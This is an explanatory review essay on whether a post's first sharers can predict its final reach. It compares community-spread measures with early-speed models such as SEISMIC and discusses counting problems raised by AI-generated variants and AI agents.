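# Can early adopters predict which AI-generated content and agent behaviour will go viral?

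## What spreads, who adopts first and what a forecast has to predict

Virality prediction means using the first few people who share something online to estimate how many will eventually share it. Platforms want such forecasts when they choose which posts to feature, and marketers want them for similar reasons. People who watch for harmful AI-generated material need them more urgently. They might have to judge whether a harmful video will reach millions based on the first fifty accounts that shared it.

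The video is already unusual at fifty shares. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced about a billion introductions of links on Twitter and found that every ten introductions led to only about three further postings. About one in 4,000 reached a hundred adopters. Hits were closer to one in a million, so most items that reach fifty shares still fall far short of a mass audience.

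An *item* is whatever researchers are tracking, such as a post, a photo or a hashtag. An *adoption* is one user sharing, endorsing or copying it. In *Predictability of Popularity*, Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016) counted loving a song on Last.fm, tweeting a link, favouriting a photo on Flickr and rating a book on Goodreads as adoptions, and measured an item's popularity by the number of people who had adopted it. A *cascade* is the chain of adoptions that follows from one starting post. In *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) give a minimal definition of a cascade as a list of users and the times at which they joined in. It takes more work to infer who got the item from whom. Goel and colleagues did this by assigning each adopter to whichever account they followed that had posted the same link most recently, which turns the list into a tree with the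 original poster at its root. They estimated that about 95% of these assignments were correct.

*Early adopters* are the first accounts to adopt an item, up to a cut-off that each study sets. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) started from the first five reshares of a Facebook photo. *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks* (Weng, Menczer and Ahn, 2013) used the first fifty tweets containing a hashtag, which may come from fewer than fifty people. Other researchers waited for a thousand adopters or more. Findings about "early adopters" can therefore concern very different stages of an item's spread.

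### Finding communities in a follower network

A *community* is a group of accounts more densely linked to one another than to the rest of the network. Researchers rarely know the groups in advance, so they use an algorithm to infer them from the links.

The Louvain algorithm is one of the most popular methods for finding communities in a network. It starts with each account in its own community, then moves accounts one at a time into whichever community most improves a score, usually modularity. Modularity compares the number of links inside each community with the number expected by chance, given how many links its members have. When no single move improves the score, the algorithm collapses each community into a point and repeats the process on the smaller network, until the score stops rising. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) reports that up to 25% of the resulting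 communities were badly connected and up to 16% consisted of separate pieces. It introduces the Leiden algorithm, which adds a step that can split a community before the collapse.

Weng and colleagues used a different method, Infomap, from Rosvall and Bergstrom's *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure* (2007). It models a walker who moves from account to account by picking links at random. The walker tends to stay inside a close-knit group because most links there lead to other members. Infomap searches for the grouping that allows the shortest description of the walk. Each group needs a unique name, but members' names can be reused in other groups, just as every city can have its own Main Street. This shortens the description because the walker rarely changes groups. On a small example network of 25 points, naming groups and members separately cut the theoretical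 minimum description length from 4.50 to 3.05 bits per step.

Which communities are found depends partly on the method. Modularity has a resolution setting, and raising it yields more and smaller groups, so the same fifty sharers might come from four communities at one setting and nine at another. Weng and colleagues built their network from mutual follows among 595,460 Twitter users. As a partial check on the effect of method, they repeated the analysis with a very different community-finding method and got similar results.

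### Simple and complex contagion

What it takes to persuade the next person determines whether it matters that fifty sharers come from one community or from twenty. In *simple contagion* a single exposure can be enough, as with a cold or a football score. In *complex contagion* adoption usually needs reinforcement from several contacts. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, stress that these contacts must be different people. A disease may take many exposures to catch and still be a simple contagion, because one sick person can supply them all. If each exposure carries a probability P of infection, E exposures carry a probability of 1 − (1 − P)^E. Centola and Macy expect complex contagion where adopting is expensive, difficult or risky, or where a story is hard to believe until a second person tells it.

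A network of ten accounts can show the difference. A, B, C, D and E all follow one another, and so do F, G, H, I and J. The only link between the two groups is between E and F. Under simple contagion, A posts an item, B, C, D and E pick it up, E passes it to F, and F passes it to G, H, I and J.

Now suppose each account adopts only after two of its contacts have, and A and B start. C, D and E adopt at once, since each has two contacts who have adopted. F has only one, E, so the cascade stops at five. If we add a tie between D and F, F adopts, but G, H, I and J still have only one adopting contact each. A further tie between D and G gives G a second, and the rest of the group follows. The two groups are now joined by three ties, which matches the count Centola and Macy derived for people in a ring. They found that if adoption takes *a* contacts, the bridge between two neighbourhoods needs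 a(a + 1)/2 ties, which is one for simple contagion, three when adoption takes two contacts and six when it takes three.

The dense ties within A and B's group let the item spread easily from them to the other members, but they also keep it inside the group, because a tie that exposes a member to a second adopter does not reach anyone new.

Researchers dispute how far this holds for real behaviour. In the example, nobody adopts after one contact and everybody adopts after two, but real people are less consistent. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges this assumption and finds that once adoption is a little noisy, links between distant parts of a network speed up spread, which reverses the example's result. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) gave simulated individuals one probability of adopting below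 the threshold and another, equal or higher, above it, and varied both. Even under the conditions that most favoured clustered networks, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations of probabilities. So reinforcement can matter a good deal even when close-knit groups aren't the best place for an item to start.

Adoptions also cluster within communities because members tend to share a language and tastes, so they may like the same video without influencing each other. Weng and colleagues deliberately count this as complex contagion too. A cascade that stays within one community is therefore weak evidence that its members needed persuading by several friends.

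### Broadcasts and chains

The word "viral" suggests that an item passes from person to person, but an item can also become popular because one account with a huge following posts it. Goel and colleagues call the latter a broadcast. To place real cascades between the two extremes they defined *structural virality* as the average distance between all pairs of nodes in the cascade tree:

ν(T) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j)

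Here n is the number of nodes, d(i, j) is the number of steps along the tree from node i to node j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. In a pure broadcast, where all fifty sharers take the video straight from the original poster, any two sharers are two steps apart and the measure is 1.96. It stays near 2 however large the broadcast grows. If the fifty instead pass the video along in single file, the measure is about 17.3.

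Structural virality was lower than the everyday meaning of "viral" suggests. Among images and videos on Twitter, even cascades of 10,000 reposts or more had a median below 3. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with large followings promote them. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news and almost zero for images and videos. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly low median of 2.05 for posts with more than 3,000 reposts on the Chinese platform Weibo.

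For this reason, it is safer to use *viral* to mean only that an item's final popularity was above a stated cut-off, such as the top 10% or the top 1%, and to describe the shape of its cascade separately. A cascade's shape also doesn't determine how it spreads across communities. For example, a celebrity whose followers belong to dozens of communities produces a cascade that is structurally close to a broadcast but isn't concentrated in a few communities.

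### What a forecast can be asked to do

An item's popularity is hard to forecast before it is posted, when only its content and the poster's record are available. Shulman and colleagues cite earlier work on Twitter in which models with extensive information about both explained less than half of the variation in popularity.

Most researchers instead wait to see an item's first adoptions before predicting its popularity, a strategy Shulman and colleagues call peeking. They have to choose how many adoptions to watch and how popular an item must become to count as a success. Waiting for a fixed number of adoptions also excludes every item that never reaches that number, which is most of them.

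Cheng and colleagues proposed forecasting continuously as a cascade grows. Each time a cascade reaches size k, the model predicts whether its final size will exceed the median for all cascades that reached k. Because cascade sizes roughly follow a power law with an exponent α near 2, that median is 2^(1/(α − 1)) × k, or about 2k, so the model is in effect predicting whether the cascade will double.

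A model can be good at predicting whether a video's shares will double but of little help in predicting which videos will reach millions, which is what a safety team cares about. If the same power law held at every size, half of the videos with fifty shares would reach a hundred, but only about one in 20,000 would reach a million. This calculation is rough, and the slightly steeper exponents that Cheng and colleagues measured, 2.1 to 2.2, would make videos that large even rarer.

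Four measures of success recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that turn out right.
- Precision is the share of items forecast to go viral that do.
- Recall is the share of viral items that the forecast caught.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen viral item above a randomly chosen non-viral one, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

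Accuracy is misleading when successes are rare. Suppose ten videos out of 10,000 go viral and a model flags forty, including eight of those ten. Its precision is 20%, its recall is 80% and its accuracy is 99.66%. A model that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, 99.9%. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a question whose two answers were equally common, so that guessing gives 50%. After five reshares, their model reached an accuracy of 79.5% and an AUC of 0.877. Accuracy rose to 92.6% when the model only had to distinguish the top quarter of cascades from the bottom quarter, so a score should be read alongside what the model had to predict.

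### What to count when the material comes from AI

Studies of human sharing differ over what counts as one item. Goel and colleagues treated every independent posting of a link as the start of its own cascade, while Weng and colleagues pooled all tweets with the same hashtag, regardless of who started using it. These studies used data from 2011 to 2013, before generative AI complicated the question further.

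Shares of a single AI-generated post can be counted in the same way as those of the video with fifty shares, but many variants of one message are harder to count. Someone can have a language model reword a claim fifty times and post each version from a different account. Counting by exact text gives fifty cascades of one adoption each, while counting by meaning gives one item with fifty adoptions. Counting by meaning also requires a decision about how loose a paraphrase can be and still count as the same item. People also copy prompts, the instructions they give to a model, and the resulting images or texts may have no link or file in common that would show how the prompt spread.

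Behaviour that AI agents copy from one another is the hardest to count. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, for example by posting or messaging. Two agents that run on the same model may do the same thing without ever having been in contact. An observer who records both as adoptions will mistake a common cause for a cascade, much as shared taste among people can be mistaken for influence.

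Researchers hold three rival views of what the first adopters reveal about items that people made and shared. Weng and colleagues hold that the best sign of what will go viral is the number of separate communities the adopters come from. Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2014) later reported in *Predicting Successful Memes Using Network and Community Structure* that early popularity is a poor sign. Shulman and colleagues found instead that most of the predictive power comes from how quickly the first few adoptions arrive, and that who the adopters are and how they connect adds little. The third view is that much of the outcome may be impossible to forecast from any early sign. It starts from an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, recounted by Cheng and colleagues, in which the same item reached very different levels of popularity in separate groups.

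## The view that spread across communities marks out what will go viral

People on Twitter mostly retweet and mention members of their own group, so a hashtag that appeals to only one group can be used heavily for a while without spreading further. If a hashtag's first users come from many groups, its appeal may not depend on belonging to any of them. Weng and colleagues measured how widely early users were spread across groups and tested whether this could identify the most popular hashtags in about a month of tweets.

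### Measuring how concentrated a hashtag is

The researchers collected a 10% sample of all public tweets from 24 March to 25 April 2012 and kept the English ones that contained a hashtag, about 122 million tweets from 14.6 million users. They studied only new hashtags, those with fewer than 20 tweets in the previous month, and used Infomap to sort users into communities based on who followed whom.

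Weng and colleagues gave Infomap no data on how often people talked to each other, so they could use its communities to test whether people communicate more within a community. Links within a community carried more retweets and mentions than links between communities. Language differences probably explain little of this, because the study kept only English tweets.

They then took the first fifty tweets containing each hashtag and measured its community concentration. One measure, usage dominance, is the share of tweets that came from the most active community. Another, usage entropy, takes every community into account:

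H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the tweets that came from community i, and the entropy is lower when the tweets are more concentrated. If the fifty tweets are spread evenly over ten communities, each share is 0.1 and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If 45 tweets come from one community and 5 from another, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Entropy reflects how evenly tweets are spread across communities, which a count of communities does not. Suppose one hashtag has ten tweets from each of five communities, while another has 46 tweets from one community and a single tweet from each of four more. Both have reached five communities, but the first has an entropy of 2.32 bits and the second only 0.56, because nearly all of its tweets come from one community.

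Weng and colleagues also calculated both measures by counting people instead of tweets, so that someone who posts the same hashtag forty times counts only once.

The study compared hashtags using only their first fifty tweets, which removes the advantage of size. A hashtag with a million tweets would otherwise reach more communities than one with a hundred simply because it has had more chances to.

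### Why viral hashtags looked like simple contagion

Communities differ in size, which makes a hashtag's entropy hard to interpret by itself. If half of all users belong to one community, about half of a hashtag's tweets should come from there by chance. To find out how much concentration to expect, Weng and colleagues simulated four ways in which a hashtag might spread:

- **Random sampling** picks tweets or users at random and ignores the network.
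- **A simple cascade** starts with a random user. At each step there is an 85% chance that a contact of some randomly chosen adopter adopts the hashtag, and a 15% chance that the process starts again from a new random user.
- **Social reinforcement** works in a similar way, but the next person to adopt is whoever has the most contacts who have already done so.
- **Homophily**, the tendency of similar people to form ties, is modelled as a simple cascade in which only contacts in the same community can adopt.

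The researchers ran each simulation until it had produced ten times as many tweets as the real hashtag had in their data, then kept a random tenth of those tweets to mimic sampling.

Even the simple cascade produced more concentration than random sampling, because most of an adopter's contacts belong to the same community. *Case studies in network community detection* (2017), a review of the field, calls this structural trapping. Reinforcement and homophily further concentrate a hashtag within a community.

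Most real hashtags were at least as concentrated as those in the reinforcement or homophily simulations, but the concentration of the most popular ones matched the simple cascade. Weng and colleagues found the same split when they counted how many times people had been exposed to a hashtag before using it. People used viral hashtags after as few exposures as in the simple cascade, and other hashtags after about as many as in the reinforcement or homophily simulations.

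This fits the earlier network of ten accounts, where an item could cross the single tie between the groups only if one exposure was enough to get someone to share it. Hashtags that anyone might use after seeing them once can therefore move between communities more easily than hashtags that people use only after some persuasion or because of a particular interest.

On this account, low concentration results from broad appeal and doesn't necessarily cause popularity. Placing a dull hashtag in ten communities, for example, wouldn't make their members like it.

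The resemblance to simple contagion is weaker evidence about how viral hashtags spread. The simple cascade restarts 15% of the time, so seven or eight of every fifty adoptions don't come from a contact. A hashtag that many people thought of independently, or saw on television, could leave a similarly scattered pattern. Weng and colleagues' result suggests that viral hashtags needed little reinforcement from friends, but it doesn't show that they passed from person to person. This may not matter much to a forecaster, since a hashtag with broad appeal could spread either way.

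### Forecasting from the first fifty tweets

Weng and colleagues next asked whether concentration could predict which hashtags would become popular. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (500 in this case), each built from a random selection of the available information.

One version of the model used only two facts about each hashtag: how many different people had posted the first fifty tweets, and how many of those people's contacts had not yet used the hashtag. A second version also used the number of communities involved, the entropy of both tweets and users, and the share of interactions that took place within a community. Both versions were trained on nine-tenths of the hashtags and tested on the remaining tenth, and this was repeated until every hashtag had been in the test group.

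The results below are for hashtags ranked by their final number of adopters. Each cell gives precision first and recall second.

| Definition of viral | Random guessing | Without community features | With community features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 27% / 27% | 52% / 50% | 72% / 68% |
| Top 20% | 17% / 17% | 45% / 40% | 64% / 60% |
| Top 10% | 9% / 9% | 17% / 13% | 62% / 42% |

For the top 10% of hashtags, the model with community features was about seven times as precise as random guessing and more than three times as precise as the model without them. At these rates, if 100 out of 1,000 hashtags went viral, the full model would flag about 68 hashtags, including about 42 of the viral ones. The model without community features would flag about 76, including about 13 of the viral ones. The full model would therefore find more of the viral hashtags with fewer false alarms, but it would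 still miss about 58 of them.

The advantage was much smaller for looser definitions of viral. For the top 30% of items, the simpler model's two features gave 52% precision, nearly double that of random guessing, and adding communities raised it to 72%. For the top 10%, the simpler model's precision fell to 17%, while the full model's stayed above 60%. Community data therefore appears most useful to forecasters looking for the most popular items.

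Weng and colleagues got similar results when they ranked hashtags by number of tweets instead of number of adopters. Precision for the top 10% of hashtags was 66% with community features and 17% without them. Recall without community features was 11%, no better than guessing.

Link clustering, the second community-finding method, gave similar results. It groups the links between accounts instead of the accounts themselves, so one person can belong to several communities, such as a workplace and a football club. Networks built from retweets or mentions instead of mutual follows also gave similar results.

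### What early popularity meant in these tests

The comparison put early popularity at a disadvantage as a predictor. Every hashtag was measured at fifty tweets, so the number of tweets could not distinguish one from another. The only remaining measures of popularity were the number of people who had posted those tweets and the number of contacts they might reach next.

The simpler model also had no information about early speed, so it couldn't distinguish a hashtag that reached fifty tweets in ten minutes from one that took ten days. Its poor performance therefore shows that information about communities adds a great deal to a count of people and their contacts, but not that it is more informative than speed.

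In their 2014 follow-up, Weng and colleagues made a broader comparison. They divided the possible signs of success into three groups:

- the influence of the early adopters
- community concentration
- the characteristics of the adoption time series, meaning how adoptions were distributed over time.

*Predicting Meme Success with Linguistic Features in a Multilayer Backpropagation Network*, by the psychologists Shubeck and Huette, describes a model of hashtag popularity in which community features were the most powerful predictors. The model did particularly well at identifying very popular and very unpopular hashtags. According to Shubeck and Huette, it could forecast a hashtag's popularity up to two months ahead.

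This is better evidence for the importance of communities than the 2013 comparison, because it included features based on timing and they were weaker predictors. Weng and colleagues also concluded here that a hashtag's early popularity is not a good predictor of its later popularity, "contrary to common belief".

The finding that early popularity is a weak sign is only weak evidence about early speed, which is a different quantity. If two hashtags each have fifty adopters, but one gained them in the past hour and the other over a week, most people would expect the first to spread further. The ranking of the three groups of features is more relevant to speed, and on that point Weng and colleagues disagree with Shulman and colleagues, who found that timing accounted for most of the predictive power.

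### An earlier result from blogs

Colbaugh and Glass (2012) had already reached a similar conclusion about communities by studying blogs. In *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events*, they wanted to know early on whether a controversy would grow into mass protest or fade away. They compare two events that seemed likely to provoke large protests among Muslims. The cartoons of Muhammad that a Danish newspaper published in 2005 led to massive protests and considerable violence, while the anger over a lecture by Pope Benedict XVI a year later soon subsided.

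Colbaugh and Glass began with a mathematical model in which an idea spreads gradually within a community and occasionally jumps to another. People within a community meet often, so the model treats the share who have adopted the idea as changing smoothly. Jumps between communities are rarer, and the model treats them as separate random events. They concluded from their analysis that an idea's eventual reach may depend crucially on how its early spread interacts with the network's division into communities and with the presence of a core, a small group of people who are densely linked to one another and close to everyone else.

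This led them to a measure called community dispersion, the number of communities in which at least one post has mentioned the item by a given time. They tested it and other measures on political memes that spread through blogs and other websites.

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) report in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* that predictions based on language features alone were 66.5% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding measures of how each meme had spread through the network raised accuracy to 92% after 24 hours and 94% after 48. Community dispersion was the most predictive measure, followed by the rate of posting. *Toward Emerging Topic Detection for Business Intelligence* (2010), an earlier version of the work, gives almost the same accuracy after 24 hours, 91.5%, and ranks the same two measures first and second, with the total number of posts third.

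Shubeck and Huette are more optimistic about predicting popularity from language. They trained a neural network on 268 memes using features such as length, swear words and emotional tone. It correctly classified 20 of the 25 memes they had held back (80%) as either more popular or less popular, but with so few test memes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. A simpler statistical model with the same features was 67.4% accurate, very close to the result for blogs. Wording probably helps to predict what will spread, but these results suggest that watching a meme spread for a day helps a lot more.

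The model's predictions would be less reliable in practice than its 92% accuracy suggests, because half of the memes in Colbaugh and Glass's test were successful, while most of the roughly 70,000 memes in the collection they drew on were not. If one meme in a hundred succeeded and the model were right 92% of the time about both successes and failures, then out of 10,000 memes it would correctly flag 92 of the 100 successes but wrongly flag 792 failures. Only about one in ten of the flagged memes would succeed.

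The blog result also doesn't fully separate spread across communities from popularity. Colbaugh and Glass compared memes after the same length of time, so some had many more posts than others. A meme with 500 posts in its first day will usually have reached more communities than one with five, even if its appeal is no broader. Community dispersion after 24 hours therefore partly measures how popular the meme already is.

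Weng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hashtags at the same number of tweets, but their 2013 model left out speed, which Colbaugh and Glass included as the rate of posting. Community measures did well under both designs, which is stronger evidence for them than either result alone.

### From sampled hashtags to single posts

These findings may not apply to the example of a harmful video that fifty accounts have shared, because that video is at a much earlier stage than any hashtag in Weng and colleagues' test. Their data came from a 10% sample, so fifty tweets stand for roughly 500 real ones, though the true number would vary by chance from one hashtag to the next, usually between about 370 and 630. Even a "new" hashtag could have had up to 19 sampled tweets in the previous month, or about 190 real ones. The people who posted the first fifty tweets in the data were therefore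 not necessarily the first to use the hashtag.

Concentration in one community may also mean something different for posts than for hashtags. Thousands of people can start using the same hashtag independently, so it can appear in many communities at once. But a video starts with the person who posts it, and that person's followers will often be the first to share it. If the first sharers all belong to one community, this may only reflect where the video started, and it would take longer to find out whether people elsewhere like it too.

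An exception is a video posted by a celebrity with a varied following, because the number of communities then reflects the celebrity's audience as much as the video. Weng and colleagues pooled all tweets with the same hashtag in their forecasts, so their results don't show how well community features would predict virality when one account supplies most of the early exposure.

The method also requires a map of the network, which platforms have but outside researchers often don't. Weng and colleagues' network covered only about 4% of the users in their tweet data. They got similar results with retweets and mentions, which suggests that an outsider could build a substitute map from public interactions, but the outsider would need to collect enough past activity to find the communities before the item appears.

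A platform might instead release its network with the names removed. *On the Simultaneous Preservation of Privacy and Community Structure in Anonymized Networks* (2016) uses viral meme prediction as one test of whether an anonymised network still has its community structure. The prediction uses much the same features as Weng and colleagues used, including the number of communities an item first reaches and how its users are distributed across them. The test assesses the quality of the anonymised network and isn't a replication of the original forecast.

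Another limitation is that Weng and colleagues trained and tested their 2013 model on hashtags from the same few weeks. The test hashtags were kept out of the training data, but that data could include other hashtags that spread at the same time or later. A real forecaster has only past data. Communities change as people follow new accounts and lose interest in old ones, so the model could be less accurate when predicting future hashtags.

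Weng (2015), in *Learning Human Dynamics with Big Data from Online Social Networks*, raised some of these concerns about the field as a whole. She warned that poor sampling can bias results, that most studies use a single platform or a snapshot in time, and that nobody outside the team can verify the findings when the data cannot be made public.

Later work by others gives the view some support. *On the Role of Conductance, Geography and Topology in Predicting Hashtag Virality* (2015) found useful information in the network around a hashtag's early adopters, in their geography and in conductance, which measures how many of a group's links lead outside it. Conductance is similar to community concentration, since a hashtag is less likely to stay within a group that has many outside links. But the paper aimed to show that such features help predict virality, and it explicitly does not claim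 that they matter more than what a hashtag is about.

More recent work combines different kinds of evidence. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) uses the content, network features and early activity over time of 46,578 memes. Reddit is already divided into named communities, so there is less need to infer them with an algorithm. However, the paper adjusts each meme's engagement for community size, so it is a better guide to which memes do unusually well for their community than to which will spread between communities.

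## The view that early speed does most of the predicting

Researchers who favour speed argue that the times of a video's first shares hold most of the useful information, and that the same rule works on sites as different as Twitter and Goodreads. A forecaster can measure speed from a list of those times, but needs a map of the network to count how many communities the first sharers come from.

Speed can be measured by timing how long an item takes to reach a set number of adoptions, or by counting its adoptions at a set age, such as one hour. If two videos are both an hour old and one has 300 shares while the other has 30, the first has spread ten times as fast on average. Early popularity therefore measures speed when items are compared at the same age, but not when they are compared at the same number of tweets, as in Weng and colleagues' 2013 test, which used fifty.

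### Early counts on Digg and YouTube

Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, counted adoptions at a fixed age. They followed 7,146 new YouTube videos and about 17,000 stories on Digg, a site where users voted for links they liked, and compared each item's early views or votes with its total after 30 days. On logarithmic scales the relationship was close to a straight line:

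ln N(t₂) = ln N(t₁) + ln r + ξ

Here N(t₁) and N(t₂) are an item's popularity at the early and later times, r is a multiplier that is the same for every item on the site, and ξ is random noise that averages zero. Later popularity is early popularity multiplied by r and by a random factor. Between a Digg story's first hour and its thirtieth day, r was 5.92, so a story with 200 votes after an hour would typically end up with about 1,180. For YouTube videos between day 7 and day 30, r was 2.13.

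The random factor raises the average above this typical figure. If half of such stories finish at twice the typical figure and the rest at half of it, they average 1.25 times the typical figure. Szabo and Huberman therefore multiply their forecast by exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the noise.

Their forecasts came within about 10% of the final count after two hours on Digg, but took ten days on YouTube. Digg stories were mostly news and fads that went stale within a day or so, while people kept finding YouTube videos through search. Early counts therefore predict best when attention fades quickly, so a harmful video that people keep searching for would be harder to forecast.

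Because the noise is multiplicative, forecast errors grow with popularity. A forecast that is 30% too low misses by 300 votes on a story that ends with 1,000, and by 30,000 on one that ends with 100,000. Szabo and Huberman expected this to make the most popular items hard to rank correctly.

Early votes also depend on the time of day. A story that reached Digg's front page at noon got about 400 votes in its first two hours, while one that arrived at midnight got about 200. To correct for this, Szabo and Huberman measured time in "digg hours". Each digg hour lasted as long as users took to cast 5,478 votes, the average for an ordinary hour. Without such a correction, a forecaster would underrate content posted at night.

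The Digg result also depends on which stories Szabo and Huberman studied. They included only stories that Digg had promoted to its front page, about 7% of submissions. Digg kept its promotion rule secret, but people believed that it favoured stories that quickly got votes from diverse parts of the network, so promotion may already have selected for stories that spread across communities. Szabo and Huberman also set aside about 11% of the promoted stories, which had received most of their votes within an hour and then stalled. They identified these stories by their final popularity, which a forecaster wouldn't know, and stories that start fast and then stall are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

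### Models in which each share leads to more

*Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (2010) criticises Szabo and Huberman for relying on a correlation without specifying how popularity evolves. It also cites its own researchers' earlier finding that Digg stories ended up less popular when they had more early votes from fans, the users who follow someone's activity on the site. Two stories with the same early vote count could therefore have different prospects depending on who voted.

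Self-exciting models do specify a mechanism: each share raises the rate of further shares for a while. Researchers first used them for earthquakes, which set off aftershocks. Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, adapted the idea to retweets:

λ(t) = p(t) × Σ nᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the rate of new retweets at time t. The sum runs over everyone who has shared the tweet so far, including the original poster. Person i has nᵢ followers and shared the tweet at time tᵢ. The function φ describes how long followers take to react. The tweet's infectiousness, p(t), is the chance that someone who sees it will retweet it.

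Followers react less to a share as time passes. Zhao and colleagues found that this reaction rate, φ, was roughly flat for five minutes and then declined along a power law. On their fitted curve, about a fifth of a share's direct retweets arrive in the first five minutes, but more than 40% arrive after the first hour. A post's infectiousness can also fall as the news gets old, or rise if an influential account shares it.

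A cascade's growth depends on how many new shares each share produces on average. This number is the infectiousness, p, times the average number of followers. The cascade keeps growing while the number is above one, but if infectiousness falls far enough to bring it below one, each generation of shares is smaller than the last and the cascade dies out.

Suppose the person who posted our harmful video has 7,000 followers, each of the fifty people who shared it has 100, and no follower appears on two lists. The video has then reached 12,000 people. Some of them haven't had time to react, so suppose that the reaction curve puts the number who have at 8,000. Fifty shares from 8,000 people gives an infectiousness of 0.625%. The remaining 4,000 should produce 25 more shares, and each of those reaches 100 new people and leads to 0.625 further shares on average. Adding up all the later generations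 gives

25 / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 67

and a forecast of about 117 shares in total.

Now suppose the same fifty people shared the video sooner, so that only 5,500 followers have had time to react. Infectiousness rises to 0.91%, each share leads to 0.91 others, and the forecast rises to 700. If only 4,000 have had time to react, each share leads to 1.25 others and the expected total is infinite. The three forecasts differ only because of the speed of sharing.

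The full SEISMIC model gives more weight to recent shares in estimating infectiousness, and scales its forecasts down to allow for tweets going stale. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a complete month of Twitter data from 2011. Its median error was 25% after ten minutes and 15% after an hour, about 30% lower than for competing methods, which included a version of Szabo and Huberman's rule. Adding follower counts to that rule barely improved it. SEISMIC also placed 78 of the 100 most retweeted tweets on a running list of 500 candidates within ten minutes of each tweet being posted.

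However, Zhao and colleagues included only tweets that eventually received at least fifty retweets, and began forecasting when a tweet reached fifty. The error after ten minutes therefore describes only tweets that reached fifty within that time, which are already unusual. Half of the tweets in the training data ended with 110 retweets or fewer, so many had little growth left to predict.

SEISMIC cannot estimate a cascade's final size while the cascade is still growing explosively. After fifteen minutes this applied to only 1.8% of tweets, but those few can include big hits. One was a tweet about the death of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi that mentioned Justin Bieber. Chevrolet's account retweeted it after about half an hour, which may have prolonged its spread. SEISMIC could not estimate the tweet's final size for the first 70 minutes, but it put the tweet on its list of likely hits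 after 30 minutes. A safety team could have used that warning without knowing the final size.

A later model of the same kind, in *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter* (2018), outperformed SEISMIC. But even better timing models may miss information that community features capture. *A Comparison of Methods for Cascade Prediction* (Guo and Shakarian, 2016) compared SEISMIC and a related model with two models that combine timing with community features, including Weng and colleagues' 2014 model. The combined models were better at identifying the top 50%, 25% and 10% of Twitter hashtags and Weibo posts.

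This suggests that communities add information to timing. However, the comparison on Twitter put SEISMIC at a disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues had designed it for single tweets. To apply it to hashtags, Guo and Shakarian lengthened the flat part of the reaction curve from five minutes to more than eight hours. The combined models were also much slower. Finding communities in the Weibo network took about six hours, and computing the features for Weng and colleagues' model took another day. A team that needs answers within minutes might accept lower accuracy or find the communities in advance.

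### Predicting whether a photo's reshares will double

Cheng and colleagues predicted whether a Facebook photo would pass the median final size, which amounts to predicting whether its reshares would double. The doubling follows from the power law. With an exponent of α, the share of cascades of size k that go on to reach some larger size x is

(k / x)^(α − 1)

Setting this share to one half gives the median, which is exactly 2k when α is 2.

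The rule fits Weng and colleagues' Twitter data well. Zhou and colleagues fitted an exponent of 1.916 to the data, which implies a median of about 107 adopters for hashtags that reach fifty. Guo and Shakarian found a median of 106 in the same data. The rule fits their Weibo data less well, with a median of 152, about three times the starting size.

Cheng and colleagues tried to forecast doubling for 150,572 photos after the first five reshares, using different kinds of information:

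| Information used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% | 0.877 |
| Timing only | 78.0% | 0.870 |
| Resharers only | 73.0% | 0.797 |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% | 0.794 |
| Structure only | 67.1% | 0.735 |
| Original poster only | 63.7% | 0.707 |
| Photo and caption only | 55.8% | 0.582 |

Adding timing to a model that already uses all the other features raises its accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, while adding those features to a model that uses only timing raises it by just 1.5. But the model without timing still does far better than guessing, so much of the information in a photo's early speed can also be found in who reshared it and how they were connected.

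Outsiders would find it hard to match the 78% accuracy, because Cheng and colleagues' timing data included how many people per hour had seen the photo, which is usually available only to the platform. The time from posting to the fifth reshare gave 72% accuracy by itself, and the average gap between the later reshares among the first five gave 73%.

Speed may also partly measure the size of the poster's audience. Pages (the accounts of companies, brands and celebrities) started 81% of the cascades, and individuals started the rest. The median page had about 74,000 followers, while the median individual had about 1,000 friends and subscribers. Predictions were above 80% accurate for pages but slightly under 70% for individuals, and the lower figure is a better guide to how accurately the spread of a harmful video from an ordinary account could be predicted.

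The shape of a cascade's first few reshares also helped predict its growth. A photo's reshares were more likely to double if the first few came directly from the original post (breadth) than if they formed a chain (depth). For photos posted by pages, breadth could be another sign of speed, since broad cascades also formed faster. But for those posted by individuals, the broadest pattern took the longest to form and led to the largest cascades, so judging these photos by speed alone would underrate them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such photos may appeal to people with fewer connections, who are also more likely to reshare.

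### The fifth adoption on four sites

A result from one site may not hold on others, so Shulman and colleagues repeated this kind of test with songs on Last.fm, photos on Flickr, books on Goodreads and links on Twitter. They used each item's first five adoptions to predict whether it would finish above the median. Using all their information, they were right 73% of the time on Goodreads, 75% on Flickr, 81% on Last.fm and 83% on Twitter.

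On every site, the most useful single predictor was how long an item took to reach its fifth adoption. A model that used only this time was more than 70% accurate on every site and achieved nearly 97% of the full model's accuracy. That percentage slightly overstates the result, because guessing is already 50% accurate. The time to the fifth adoption provided roughly 90% of the full model's improvement over guessing.

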